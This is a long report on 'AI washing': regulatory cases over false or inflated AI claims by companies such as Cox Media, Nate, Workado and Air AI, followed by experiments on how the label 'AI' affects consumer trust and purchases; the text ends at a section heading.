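- Does the seller exaggerate what the product can do? A performance claim is deceptive if it lacks scientific support, or if it holds only for certain users or conditions.
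- Does the seller promise that the product does something better than a product without AI? This needs proof too, and a seller who can't get the proof shouldn't make the claim.
- Does the seller know the risks? A company can't blame its supplier, or plead that the technology is a "black box", when something goes wrong.
- Does the product actually use AI at all? FTC technologists can "look under the hood" to find out.

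The FTC warned that using an AI tool during development is not the same as having AI in the product. It would therefore be risky to sell a washing machine as "AI-powered" if it only looks up washing times in a table, even if a deep network at the factory had calculated all the times. The maker could avoid the problem by advertising "washing times calculated with AI".

The post explains how the FTC might apply the law but is not itself law. Debevoise reports that the current administration has removed some of the FTC's earlier guidance. Section 5 still applies, and the FTC has continued to bring cases under it.

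### Claims with no AI behind them

In one of the clearest cases, Cox Media Group sold mailing lists as the product of AI. From 2023, it offered small businesses a marketing service called "Active Listening". "It may seem like black magic, but it's not-it's AI", the company wrote on its website. It said that AI detected relevant conversations through phones, televisions and smart speakers, so that a business could advertise to people who had just talked about needing its services.

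The FTC's August 2026 complaint, *In the Matter of CMG Media Corporation*, alleges that the service used no voice data and that Cox was reselling, at a large markup, lists of e-mail addresses bought from data brokers. Cox had also promised businesses an audience of nearby customers, such as people within ten miles of Orlando, but the lists contained people from all over the country.

The FTC alleged that Cox had not used AI to detect conversations, but its formal charge covers voice data, consent and location, and does not mention AI. It is much easier to establish whether a company received recordings from people's phones than whether its software deserves to be called AI. The case was settled, and the FTC (2026) finalised the orders on 27 August. The Desk's *FTC finalizes settlement with Cox Media over AI-based advertising product* (2026) reports that Cox will pay $880,000 and two marketing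 firms involved in the product will pay $25,000 each.

The SEC's first well-known cases of this kind concerned two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia told clients that it used their collective data to "make our artificial intelligence smarter" and to predict which companies would succeed. The SEC found that the firm did not have the AI and machine learning capabilities it claimed. Global Predictions called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". According to Debevoise, the SEC found that claim false as well.

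Both firms settled in March 2024. WilmerHale's *SEC Brings Two More "AI Washing" Enforcement Actions Against Investment Advisers* (2024) lists penalties of $225,000 for Delphia and $175,000 for Global Predictions. The SEC's finding about Delphia concerned the capabilities the firm had advertised, so it doesn't show that Delphia used no algorithms at all. Global Predictions' false claim to be the "first" also doesn't show that the firm had no AI.

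### Simple methods sold as AI

Few legal cases involve a seller passing off ordinary automation as AI, even though people often complain about it. One example is part of a larger fraud case against the founder of Nate, a shopping app. He had repeatedly told people that Nate did not use "dumb bots", meaning scripts that follow fixed steps. According to the Justice Department, he then told his engineers in late 2021 to build bots to help with holiday orders. The main accusation, though, was that people were placing the orders by hand.

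The other examples come from outside the courts. The National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's self-regulatory body, has considered whether sellers properly described "smart" product attributes as AI. Debevoise lists this among the issues on which the division has recommended changes, though its recommendations don't have the force of law. South Korea's 2025 sweep of appliance ads also ended without a ruling.

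Buyers can also sue. Debevoise describes American class actions in which customers say they paid extra for an "AI-powered" product that was no better than an ordinary one. Suppose the word "AI" added $10 to the price of a fan and 100,000 people bought it. Together they would have lost $1 million, but no single buyer would hire a lawyer over $10. A class action combines their claims, but their lawyers would still have to show that the fan's control program isn't AI and that the word raised the price.

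### Human workers behind the "AI"

The Nate app was supposed to let people buy from any online shop with a single tap, using AI to fill in the order forms. Federal prosecutors in New York charged its founder, Albert Saniger, in April 2025. The Justice Department alleges that hundreds of contractors in a call centre in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand. Saniger allegedly restricted access to a dashboard that showed how many orders the software had handled, and told staff the figures were a trade secret.

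According to PhilSTAR Life, prosecutors said Nate's automation rate was "effectively zero percent". After a natural disaster in the Philippines in October 2021 caused a backlog of orders, Saniger allegedly had an employee set up a second call centre in Romania. He faces one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years. These are accusations rather than findings by a court.

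The charges concern what Nate's investors believed. Customers presumably cared mainly about receiving the right shoes, regardless of who typed in the order. A false claim about automation can be more material to investors, because a company that needs people for every order must hire more of them as it grows, while software can handle extra orders at little cost.

Presto, which sold a voice system that takes orders at drive-through restaurants, had working speech recognition. Inquirer Pop's *Former CEO charged with fraud for faking AI* cites a 2023 Bloomberg report that outsourced workers helped with 70% of its orders. In a settled order in January 2025, the SEC found that Presto had at first used another company's speech technology without telling investors. Presto later claimed that its own version had eliminated human order-taking, when most orders still needed a person. The SEC imposed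 no fine after considering the company's poor finances and cooperation.

#### Amazon's Just Walk Out shops

In Amazon's Just Walk Out shops, customers take what they want and leave, and the system uses cameras and sensors to charge them. In 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that about 700 of every 1,000 sales in 2022 had needed human review and that around 1,000 people in India worked on the system. Many later articles concluded that the shops had never really been automated.

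Amazon said this was wrong. It said the workers mainly labelled video to improve the system and checked only a small minority of visits, when the software was unsure what someone had taken. It also said nobody was watching live video to write the receipts. No regulator or court has decided whether the news outlet or Amazon was right about the numbers.

The two accounts may partly refer to different kinds of work. A worker who labels video of an earlier sale to train the model could be counted as reviewing that sale, even though the software had already produced the receipt. Training depends on labelled examples, so the presence of human workers doesn't prove that the AI is fake.

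A more useful test is what would happen if the workers stopped for a day. If the accusations are true, Nate would have processed almost no orders. By Amazon's account, most shoppers would still have received correct receipts, but the system would have improved more slowly. The figure of 700 in 1,000 isn't enough to check Amazon's account, because it doesn't show what the reviewers did in each case.

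Companies can also use hidden people to do the AI's supposed work in a demonstration. Atleson (2025), in *Unpacking Notable Details From FTC's 'AI Washing' Cases*, calls this "artificial artificial intelligence". Atleson, who worked for the FTC until recently, warns that the agency has long pursued deceptive demonstrations of other products.

### AI that did less than the seller promised

Workado sold a program that estimated whether a person or an AI had written a text. The company claimed the program was more than 98% accurate on all kinds of text. According to the FTC, it was only about 53% accurate in tests on non-academic text. At that rate, it would misjudge about 47 of every 100 blog posts, instead of about two.

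Workado's detector did contain machine learning. The FTC alleged that Workado had advertised the model as trained on varied material, including blog posts and Wikipedia, when its training had prepared it to classify only academic writing effectively. A seller can therefore make a misleading claim by applying an honest test result to other kinds of text. Workado settled in April 2025. The order prohibits the company from making claims about how well its detectors work without reliable evidence, and Atleson adds that it had to notify its customers.

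Air AI made much bolder claims about its telephone agent. DLA Piper's *FTC's latest AI-washing case* (2025) quotes the company's promises of "infinite memory", "perfect recall" and the ability to act on its own in more than 5,000 applications. The company also said the agent could replace sales staff. The FTC alleged that the agent often could not place calls, schedule appointments or take down an e-mail address. It also alleged that buyers had to write answers in advance to every question a caller might ask. Needing so many prepared answers would remove much of the agent's advantage over a phone menu.

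Some customers reportedly lost up to $250,000, partly because Air AI also sold them licences and coaching with promises of large earnings. In March 2026 the FTC announced a settlement that bans the owners from selling business opportunities. It includes a judgment of $18 million, but the owners have to pay only $50,000 because they could not afford the rest.

Two cases from late 2024 concerned systems that sort people. The FTC accused Evolv of making false claims about its AI-powered security scanners, which schools used to look for weapons. It said one scanner had missed a seven-inch knife later used to stab a student. The settlement let some schools cancel their contracts. IntelliVision settled allegations that it lacked evidence for its claim that its facial recognition software was free of racial and gender bias. Such a claim is very hard to substantiate, because the maker would have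 to measure error rates for every group and find no meaningful differences.

#### Apple's missing features

Apple advertised AI features before it had finished them. In autumn 2024 it promoted the iPhone 16 with Apple Intelligence, a set of features that included a more capable version of its voice assistant, Siri. In one commercial, a woman asked Siri for the name of a man she had met at a café months earlier. In March 2025 Apple postponed features like this one and withdrew the commercial, and buyers sued the company the same month.

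In April 2025 the National Advertising Division recommended that Apple change or drop the words "Available Now", because Apple had released some features only in later updates and had not released the new Siri at all. Apple disagreed with part of the decision but agreed to follow it. The phone contained deep networks, so "AI phone" would have been accurate. The disputed claim was about when the features were available, which does not depend on how AI is defined.

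*"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (Fleischaker, 2026) lists early claims of this kind among the watchdog's recurring concerns about AI advertising, along with productivity claims based on users' impressions instead of measurements.

### How many cases the FTC has brought

Published counts of the FTC's AI cases differ. DLA Piper, a law firm, counted the Air AI case as the twelfth since the start of 2024 and the fourth of 2025. Global Law Experts' *FTC Brings Dozen AI-Washing Enforcement Cases in 2025* (2026), a press release from a directory of lawyers, reports at least a dozen in 2025 alone but doesn't name any. Fleischaker also gives "more than a dozen" for that year.

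A recount supports DLA Piper. In a summary of its AI work, the FTC (2025) listed its cases up to January 2025, including one, Automators AI, that dates from 2023. The rest of that list and the cases filed by the end of August 2025 give the following:

| Company | Filed | What it sold |
|---|---|---|
| FBA Machine | 2024 | Online shops run for the buyer |
| Ascend Ecom | 2024 | Online shops run for the buyer |
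| Ecommerce Empire Builders | 2024 | Training and online shops |
| NGL Labs | 2024 | A messaging app with "AI" moderation |
| DoNotPay | 2024 | Legal services |
| Rytr | 2024 | A writing tool that could produce fake reviews |
| Evolv | 2024 | Security scanners |
| IntelliVision | 2024 | Facial recognition |
| accessiBe | 2025 | Software to make websites accessible |
| Click Profit | 2025 | Online shops run for the buyer |
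| Workado | 2025 | An AI text detector |
| Air AI | 2025 | A telephone agent and business coaching |

The FTC would have needed eight more cases in the last four months of 2025 to reach a dozen that year. It mentioned no such increase in its Senate testimony in April 2026, although it didn't list every case. People may have arrived at the dozen by counting orders as well as new cases. In 2025 the FTC obtained or finalised orders against five of the companies it had pursued in 2024, which brings the total to nine. Or someone may have misread "the twelfth since 2024".

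The total also depends on what counts as an AI case. Inside Privacy's *FTC challenges deceptive artificial intelligence claims* includes Cleo AI, which used an AI model to decide how much cash to advance to its customers. The FTC objected to Cleo AI's claims about the size and timing of the advances, not its claims about the model. Atleson's count of at least 13 cases since 2023 also covers claims about "other automated tools".

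Rytr is unusual on the list because the FTC objected that its tool could generate large numbers of false reviews, not that it failed to work. In December 2025 the FTC set aside its order against the company after concluding that neither of its legal arguments had been sound. Anyone counting companies that overstated their AI should probably leave out Rytr, which reduces the total to eleven.

### Why the cases say little about appliances

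Five of the twelve companies sold ways to make money, and none sold a fan, a washing machine or a toothbrush. Ascend Ecom promised thousands of dollars a month from online shops with "cutting edge" AI tools, and the FTC put its customers' losses at $25 million or more. FBA Machine allegedly took more than $15 million. Everything-PR, a public relations site, notes that the largest judgments in these cases concerned promised earnings rather than the accuracy of a product.

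The FTC also has a legal reason to pursue such schemes. In its testimony, the FTC explains that the Supreme Court has stopped it from using its main court procedure to recover money for violations of Section 5. It can still recover money when a company breaks certain rules, including one on selling business opportunities, which it accused Air AI of breaking. A misleadingly marketed fan would usually fall under Section 5 alone.

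Fraud against investors also receives more attention than false labels on cheap products. In June 2024 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Joonko, a recruitment company that advertised AI for finding diverse job candidates. The SEC alleged that she had raised at least $21 million by lying about Joonko's customers, its revenue and the number of candidates on its platform. The SEC's enforcement director called the case "old school fraud" that used fashionable words. The alleged lies would have misled investors just as badly if the AI had worked perfectly, though newspapers often list the case as AI washing.

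This selection effect can hide the most common false claims entirely. Suppose a market contains 990 fans with false AI labels and ten fraudulent investment schemes, and a regulator has enough staff for ten cases. If it chooses the cases with the largest losses per victim, its records will contain ten schemes and no fans, although 99% of the false claims were about fans. So the absence of appliances from the FTC's list doesn't show that appliance makers label their products accurately.

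Small businesses appear as buyers in these cases more often than households do. Atleson notes that the FTC's four most recent AI cases at the time he wrote (Evolv, IntelliVision, accessiBe and Workado) all involved sales to businesses. A company that pays for a telephone agent soon notices if it can't make calls, but someone whose fan keeps the room cool has little reason to complain, whatever program controls the fan.

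### British and South Korean rules on evidence

The UK and South Korea both require advertisers to hold evidence before they publish a factual claim. The UK code, which the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) enforces, requires documentary evidence for any claim that consumers are likely to regard as objective, but allows obvious exaggeration that doesn't materially mislead people. The ASA applies these rules to AI by advising advertisers not to claim AI features that don't exist.

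The ASA can have an ad withdrawn, but it cannot fine the advertiser. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to decide without going to court that a company has broken consumer law, and to fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. As in the United States, it matters whether a misleading claim is likely to change what an average consumer decides.

South Korea's Fair Trade Commission announced a proposal on 23 June 2026 to require stronger evidence for AI advertising claims, according to MLex's *South Korea proposes stricter substantiation rules for AI advertising claims* (2026). South Korean law already puts the burden of proof on the seller, but the detailed notice on how to apply it has hardly changed since 2015 and doesn't mention AI.

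Lawyers at the Korean firm Lee & Ko describe the changes in an article published by Chambers (2026), a legal directory. The new text would expressly cover claims about AI functions, such as "safer through artificial intelligence (AI) technology". A seller would still have 15 days to send its evidence after the KFTC asked for it. The maximum extension would fall from 30 days to 15, and sellers could get one only for serious reasons such as a fire or bankruptcy. If the seller kept running the ad without sending the evidence, the KFTC could order it to stop until the evidence arrived. The KFTC also plans to give businesses a checklist for testing their own claims.

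Public comments closed on 13 July 2026. After that date, the lawyers still described the amendments as a proposal that they expected the KFTC to adopt. The draft guidelines with examples of "AI" products, which the KFTC published in October, are a separate measure.

A rule like this suits appliances better than a fraud case. The regulator doesn't need to take a fan apart or wait for someone to lose money, because the maker has to explain why it calls the fan "AI". The maker could instead delete the word and send no explanation, as the sellers in the 2025 sweep could. Shoppers would then see fewer doubtful labels, but they still wouldn't know what was in the fans they had already bought.

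## Experiments on the word "AI", trust and buying

Lawyers who argue that the word "AI" raised the price of a fan have to show how the word affects buyers. Experiments can show this because the researchers decide who sees the word, whereas court records and counts of advertisements cannot. In most experiments so far, people reacted to "AI" less favorably than its popularity with sellers would suggest, but the results depend heavily on which word or person the researchers compared it with.

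### How the experiments work

Researchers write two versions of a product description that differ in a single term and randomly assign each person to read one. Suppose 200 people read about a fan that adjusts its speed to the room temperature. A random half read about an "AI fan", and the others read about an "automatic fan". They all then rate how likely they would be to buy it, from 1 to 7. Researchers call this rating purchase intention.

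Sales figures like LG's for its AI air conditioners can reflect a product's other features as well as its label. A randomized experiment avoids this problem because everyone rates the same fan, and random assignment makes people who love gadgets about equally common in both groups. If the average ratings differ by more than chance would explain, the word must have caused the difference.

Suppose the "AI fan" gets an average rating of 4.2 and the "automatic fan" 4.6, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.5 in each group. Cohen's d, the usual measure of effect size, is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation, which here is 0.4 / 1.5, or about 0.27. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one. With a d of 0.27, a random person from the "automatic" group would rate the fan higher than a random person from the "AI" group about 57% of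 the time, compared with 50% if the word made no difference.

People can give a product a high rating without spending any money, so a rating is weaker evidence than a purchase. The result also applies only to the two terms compared. For example, people might prefer an "automatic fan" to an "AI fan" but still prefer an "AI fan" to a plain "fan".

### "AI" compared with "high tech"

Mesut Cicek, Dogan Gursoy and Lu Lu published the best-known experiments of this kind in a hospitality marketing journal in June 2024. More than 1,000 American adults took part, according to Washington State University's *Using the term ‘artificial intelligence’ in product descriptions reduces purchase intentions*. Cicek said the team tested eight categories of products and services, and mentioning AI was a disadvantage in all of them. The trade magazine Electronic Specifier's summary of the six experiments, *Why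 does AI in product descriptions reduce purchase intentions?*, mentions televisions, refrigerators, vacuum cleaners, cars, customer service and a tool for diagnosing illness.

The accounts differ on what the group that did not see the term "AI" read. Washington State University describes two texts about a smart television that were identical except that only one included the term "artificial intelligence". According to Electronic Specifier, one group read that the television was "AI-powered" and the other that it used "new technology". *‘Why do I need AI in my coffee maker?’*, a Fortune article by Rogelberg (2024), reports a similar contrast from Gursoy, who said that purchase intention fell in every case "whenever we mentioned 'AI' versus 'high tech'".

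The experiments compared "AI" with "high tech", which is itself a selling phrase. If "high tech" raised purchase intention by half a point over a plain description and "AI" raised it by a quarter of a point, "AI" would score lower even though it made the television more attractive. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a seller could do better with "high tech" than with "AI", but weaker evidence that adding "AI" to a plain description puts buyers off.

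Neither the university nor the press reported how large the drop was. A drop of a tenth of a point in every experiment would be as consistent as a drop of two points, but would matter much less to a shop. Reports also disagree on the number of participants. Rogelberg gives about 200, which may be the size of one experiment, since just over 1,000 people across six experiments would average somewhat fewer than 200 each.

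#### Emotional trust and risk

Cicek, Gursoy and Lu attribute the drop to reduced emotional trust, which is a feeling of being safe with a product rather than a judgement that it works well. They supported this with a mediation analysis, which measures how much the word "AI" lowers emotional trust and how much less willing people are to buy when their emotional trust is lower. Multiplying these two effects gives the part of the drop that trust could account for.

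The researchers randomly assigned the word "AI" but not people's feelings, so someone who disliked the television for another reason could have reported both low trust and low interest. Lower trust is a plausible explanation for the drop in interest, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the drop itself.

The word "AI" hurt risky products, such as cars and medical diagnosis, more than vacuum cleaners and customer service. Tulfo reports in the CNN article *Brands should avoid this popular term. It’s turning off customers* that most people in both the high-risk and the low-risk group would not have bought the product. Most people who read about a vacuum cleaner on a given day do not want one, so this result is less bad for AI than it sounds. The appliances that critics of AI washing usually complain about are low-risk, so the word probably matters less for them than headlines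 about the study implied.

According to a later report from the same university, Hollenbeck's *Disclosing AI Integration in Hospitality Services Can Erode Customer Trust*, people may trust hotels and restaurants less when they learn that the service uses AI. Gursoy also worked on that study, so it extends the earlier finding but is not an independent check of it. No other team appears to have repeated the six experiments with the same descriptions.

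### Ten names for one kind of system

A comparison of only two terms can't show whether people dislike AI in particular or any technical name. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2022) compared ten terms that researchers had used for software that makes decisions or helps people make them. The terms included "algorithm", "automated system", "computer program", "machine learning" and "sophisticated statistical model".

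In the first study, 397 people, mostly from the United Kingdom, each saw one of the ten terms with no further explanation. They rated statements such as "[the term] is complex" from 1 to 5. They rated "artificial intelligence" as more complex, more capable and more like a person than "automated system", but less familiar. They also rated it as more capable than "machine learning", although machine learning is the method behind most of today's AI. They rated "computer" and "computer program" as about as capable as AI and easier for humans to control.

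A seller who changes "automated" to "AI" can therefore expect the product to sound more capable but also stranger. This may partly explain why sellers like the word even though it doesn't persuade buyers.

The same people then judged whether the system would do better or worse than a human at 13 tasks, such as predicting the weather and diagnosing mental illness. The term made no significant difference. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating varied by 0.18 points across the ten terms and by 1.84 points across the tasks. Langer and colleagues suspect that the comparison with humans led people to treat every term as "not a human". Alternatively, people may judge a system by its task and rely on the name only when they have nothing else to go on.

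#### Fairness and trust at work

For the second study, Langer and colleagues gave 622 people a short story about an employee called Chris. In one version, a system told him which machine part to check. In the other, it rated his work by analysing his calls with customers. Each story called the system by one of six of the terms, or had "a manager" in its place.

People considered the decision fairer when an "algorithm" or a "sophisticated statistical model" made it than when "artificial intelligence" did. They also trusted the algorithm, the statistical model and the "robot" more than AI. Their answers to a longer set of questions about whether the procedure was just did not differ between the terms.

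Langer and colleagues describe these as overall differences, but because of how they set up their regression, the figures apply only to the story about rating calls. In the story about machine parts, the "sophisticated statistical model" was rated lowest on both fairness and trust, so no term was the best choice in every case. Only about 44 people read each of the 14 versions of the story, which is a small number for ranking terms that differ slightly.

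The study also showed that a researcher's choice of word can affect the conclusion. In the story about machine parts, people trusted the manager significantly more than an "algorithm" or "artificial intelligence", but not significantly more than a "computer program" or a "robot". Researchers who used only the term "computer program" would have concluded that people trust software and managers about equally with such a task.

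### Whether people follow advice from "AI"

In *AI Washing* (2023), Dirk Leffrang and Oliver Müller measured what people did with a system's advice, because people can say they trust a system and then ignore it. Across two experiments, 120 participants estimated a number, received advice and could then change their estimate. They had an incentive to answer accurately.

The measure is called the weight of advice. In his doctoral dissertation, *Imperfections of Machine Learning*, Leffrang (2025) gives the example of someone who first guesses 40, receives the advice 50 and settles on 42. This person has moved 2 of the 10 points towards the advice, so the weight is 0.2. The weight is 0 if someone ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it completely.

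Leffrang and Müller gave participants the same advice but varied the adviser's label. Participants followed a person's advice more when the label suggested more expertise. Labels for algorithms had no significant effect on how much participants followed the advice, although participants said they perceived the differently labelled algorithms differently. A software company that renames its statistical model "AI" might therefore change what customers say about it more than how they use it. Sham-AI studies have found a similar pattern. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), the label raised expectations but not performance.

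With 120 participants, the study could easily have missed a small effect. *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) reports five studies of a more specific label, with 1,167 people and tasks from finance and healthcare. Participants used algorithms more when they were labelled "learning", meaning that their predictions would become more accurate over time. Unlike "AI", whose implications people have to guess, "learning" gives them a reason to expect better advice. If the result also holds for appliances, a false claim that a fan learns could mislead buyers more than a vague claim that it has AI.

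### An insurer that lied about AI

In most of these experiments, people never find out whether the label is true, but Greg Nyilasy and Harsha Gangadharbatla told their participants in *AI-washing* (2025). They asked 401 Americans to imagine buying health insurance from a fictitious company that claimed either to use AI in its services or not to. The participants then read that they had fallen ill a few months later and that the insurer had paid most of the costs, but less than they had expected. Finally, they learned whether the company had used AI to calculate the payment.

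This gives four combinations of claim and fact, with about 100 people in each. The table shows the average ratings from 1 to 7.

| What the insurer said and did | Attitude to the company | Intention to renew | Feeling of betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said it used AI, and did (honest use) | 2.49 | 2.04 | 5.06 |
| Said it used AI, but did not (boasting) | 2.44 | 2.22 | 5.20 |
| Said it used no AI, but did (denial) | 2.12 | 1.95 | 5.51 |
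| Said it used no AI, and did not (honest non-use) | 3.39 | 3.06 | 4.37 |

Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla compared each dishonest company with an honest one that had made the same claim. Participants rated a company that falsely claimed to use AI 0.05 points lower on attitude than one that truthfully claimed to, a difference well within chance. They rated a company that falsely denied using AI 1.27 points lower than one that truthfully denied it, a large effect (d = 0.97). The researchers concluded that consumers punish companies for hiding their use of AI but not for falsely claiming to use it.

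A company can change what it says more easily than what it does, so one deciding whether to lie would compare honesty with lying while its actual use of AI stays the same. An insurer without AI scored 3.39 when it admitted that and 2.44 when it falsely claimed to use AI, a drop of 0.95 points (a d of about 0.7). An insurer with AI scored 2.49 when it was honest and 2.12 when it denied using AI, a drop of only 0.37 points. On this comparison, the false claim did more damage than the denial, and the difference was larger for the intention to renew, which fell by 0.84 points with the false claim and 0.09 with the denial.

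People therefore rated the company that boasted about AI no lower than the one that used AI honestly, but they already disliked honest AI use. The only company they rated clearly higher than the rest neither claimed to use AI nor used it.

Every participant also read about a disappointing payment, which helps to explain why all four average attitude scores are below 4, the middle of the scale. In the honest-use version, AI had calculated the low figure, so people may have blamed it for the result. If the insurer had paid more than expected, honest use might have scored well, and a company that only pretended to use AI might have looked worse by comparison. The experiment did not test this. Health insurance is also a sensitive case in the United States, where insurers have angered people by using algorithms to help refuse claims.

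The denial was also a clearer lie than the boast. The denying insurer said it used no AI in its services and then used it for the payment. The boasting insurer claimed to use AI "in providing their services", and the customer learned that it had not used AI to calculate the coverage. Both could be true if the company used AI to answer the phone. This may be part of why participants reacted more strongly to the denial, although 91 of the 100 people in the boasting group answered that the company did not use AI.

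Unlike these participants, owners of a fan with a false AI label usually never learn that the label is false.

### AI in place of a person

Nyilasy was also one of the researchers who found that AI can make a product more attractive. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) tested whether people would prefer to buy from a company that used AI to check whether it followed its own ethical rules. In the first experiment, 259 people read about an athletic shoe company that wanted to source and manufacture its shoes ethically. Either an AI system called Evalu8 or one of the firm's executives did the checking, and the work was described the same way in both cases.

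Purchase intention averaged 4.88 with the AI and 4.53 with the executive, a small effect (d = 0.26). The team repeated the experiment with 396 Australian students and found differences of 0.50 points for milk and 0.38 for T-shirts. The gap was much larger in a test about a bank with 299 people, where the AI scored 5.24 and the human 4.21 on a measure that combined purchase intention with ratings of how appropriate the checking was.

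The likely reason is that people suspected the executive's motives. All the companies had a financial reason to ignore problems, and the bank, for example, paid its executives according to profits. People in the bank experiment rated the human checker's ulterior motives at 4.36 on average and the AI's at 3.02. An independent inspector with a fixed salary might have done much better than an executive who earns more by overlooking child labour.

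The opposite happened in medicine, where most patients have no reason to think that their doctor profits from bad advice. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* describes an experiment in which everyone read the same advice, but some believed it came from a doctor, others from AI, and others from both. People who thought AI was involved rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic, and were less willing to follow it.

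These results are compatible with those of Cicek, Gursoy and Lu, because they concern a choice between AI and a person for a particular job, while the television experiment concerns a choice between two descriptions of a machine. The AI in the shoe experiment was not in the shoes, so "AI-checked factories" might help sell trainers that would sell less well as "AI-powered trainers".

### Labels on AI-made content

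Many experiments on "AI labels" concern a third subject: AI-generated text, pictures or advertisements. These labels describe how the content was made, and laws increasingly require them. The results are easy to confuse with those on products, especially because these experiments include some of the best field data.

In *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, Choi, Ghose and colleagues ran a nine-month experiment with 152,634 shoppers on a large car-sales website in Asia, where the cars cost about $62,000 on average. Each car's page showed either no summary of customer reviews or one of six versions. The summary listed either strengths and weaknesses or only strengths, and it was labeled "AI-Generated", labeled "Human Editor-Generated", or left unlabeled.

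| Summary of reviews | Label | Shoppers | Purchases | Purchases per 10,000 shoppers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 21,153 | 60 | 28 |
| Strengths and weaknesses | None | 21,722 | 70 | 32 |
| Strengths and weaknesses | Human | 21,807 | 97 | 44 |
| Strengths and weaknesses | AI | 22,571 | 38 | 17 |
| Strengths only | None | 21,830 | 85 | 39 |
| Strengths only | Human | 21,824 | 110 | 50 |
| Strengths only | AI | 21,727 | 87 | 40 |

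With a balanced summary, the AI label cut purchases by nearly half, from 70 without a label to 38 with one. These numbers are small, but a gap this large between groups of this size is unlikely to be chance, and the drop remained after Choi and colleagues allowed for price, brand and other differences. But the label also made people more likely to ask for an appointment with a dealer, which they did for 3.0% of the cars they looked at, compared with 2.5% without a label.

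Choi and colleagues attribute both results to people's belief that the AI had processed a great many reviews. People therefore found the cars' strengths convincing enough to visit the dealer, but also took the weaknesses seriously enough to decide against buying. If they are right, the label reduced sales because people trusted the AI more, the opposite of the mechanism Cicek, Gursoy and Lu proposed. Sales fell more for cars with more reviews, which supports this explanation but doesn't prove it.

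When the summary listed only strengths, the AI label made hardly any difference to purchases (40 per 10,000 shoppers, against 39 without a label). The boost that Choi and colleagues attribute to AI disclosure in this case appears only in comparison with other groups, such as shoppers who saw no summary. The experiment is strong evidence about labels on review summaries, but not about how an "AI car" would sell, because the cars were the same and the label was on the text.

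The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* reports a field test in which disclosing that AI had helped make an ad reduced the share of people who clicked on it by about 31.5%. At that rate, an ad that would get 1,000 clicks without the label would get about 685 with it. Clicks are actual behaviour, unlike ratings, but most don't lead to a sale.

Outside shops, AI labels on content often have narrower effects. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) used a nationally representative sample of 3,861 people. An AI label on a news article about a proposed policy made readers think the article was less accurate and reduced their interest in the policy, but did not change their support for it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), labels also did not make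 messages less persuasive.

Results may be weak partly because readers overlook labels or don't believe them. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either a news agency's photo or a matching AI image, with or without a label. Average demand for the outlet's newsletter hardly changed. But people who thought the picture came from AI were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the newsletter, even when it was a real photo. The researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so people who already distrusted the outlet may have been quicker to suspect a fake.

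### Do the results conflict?

Most of the disagreement between the experiments arises because they compared "AI" with different things. "AI" did worse than "high tech" on televisions, worse than "algorithm" for judging an employee and worse than a doctor for medical advice, but better than an executive whose bonus was at stake. People's guesses about the alternative could explain all of these results, which a general liking or dislike of the word could not.

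The product matters too, since Cicek, Gursoy and Lu found a larger drop for risky purchases. Country may also matter. Yonhap's *Over 80 pct of Koreans interested in AI appliances* reports that about 84% of 1,000 people surveyed in South Korea would consider buying home appliances with AI. The survey had no comparison group, so this may not contradict the American result. If 90% would have considered the same appliances without AI, the Korean figure would also show a drop.

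The effect of the experiments' timing is harder to judge. Langer and colleagues published their experiments before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and Gursoy told CNN that few people had any idea about AI before then. People who now use a chatbot every day may find "AI" more familiar than the participants did, or may have learned to expect mistakes from it. Only repeating the experiments with new participants could distinguish between these possibilities.

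At the CES trade show in January 2026, Dell's head of product, Kevin Terwilliger, said computer buyers are "not buying based on AI" and that the term probably confuses them. PC Gamer's *Dell's CES 2026 chat was the most pleasingly un-AI briefing I've had* reports that Dell had changed its message from a year earlier, when it centred on the "AI PC". His remark is notable because Dell had reason to want the label to attract buyers, but it is one executive's summary, not a sales figure.

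Columbia Business School describes large experiments on a global shopping site in which AI tools, such as better search and chatbots that answer pre-purchase questions, led more people to complete their orders. The experiments measured the effect of the tools, not of what the site called them. A shopper can benefit from a search engine that uses a deep network and still prefer a television without "AI" on the box.

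Nobody appears to have published a field experiment in which half of a shop's visitors see an "AI fan", the other half see the same fan without the word, and researchers count the sales. One obstacle is the number of visitors needed. Suppose 2% of the people who look at the fan normally buy it and the word "AI" lowers this to 1.8%. A researcher would need about 73,000 visitors for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Few universities can arrange that, but large online marketplaces could, and some may already know the answer from their own tests.

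## Experiments with products falsely labelled as AI

The word "AI" may still affect buyers after they have paid. Someone who believes that a fan is learning the household's habits may feel more comfortable in front of it, even if its program is a single written rule. Researchers call this the AI placebo effect, a change in expectations, experience or performance caused by believing that an AI is helping when none is. In experiments, the belief usually raises people's expectations but has much less effect, if any, on their performance.

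### Sham AI

A sham AI is the equivalent of a medical placebo, such as a sugar pill. Researchers tell people that an AI is helping them with a task, but the supposed AI does nothing. The same people, or a second group, also do the task believing they have no help. Since the task and equipment are identical, any average difference beyond chance must come from what people believe.

When each participant does the task with and without the false label, researchers vary the order, because people improve with practice. They usually ask participants beforehand how well they expect to do, ask afterwards how well they think they did, and record the actual score. A false label could change people's opinion of their performance without changing the performance.

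### Word puzzles

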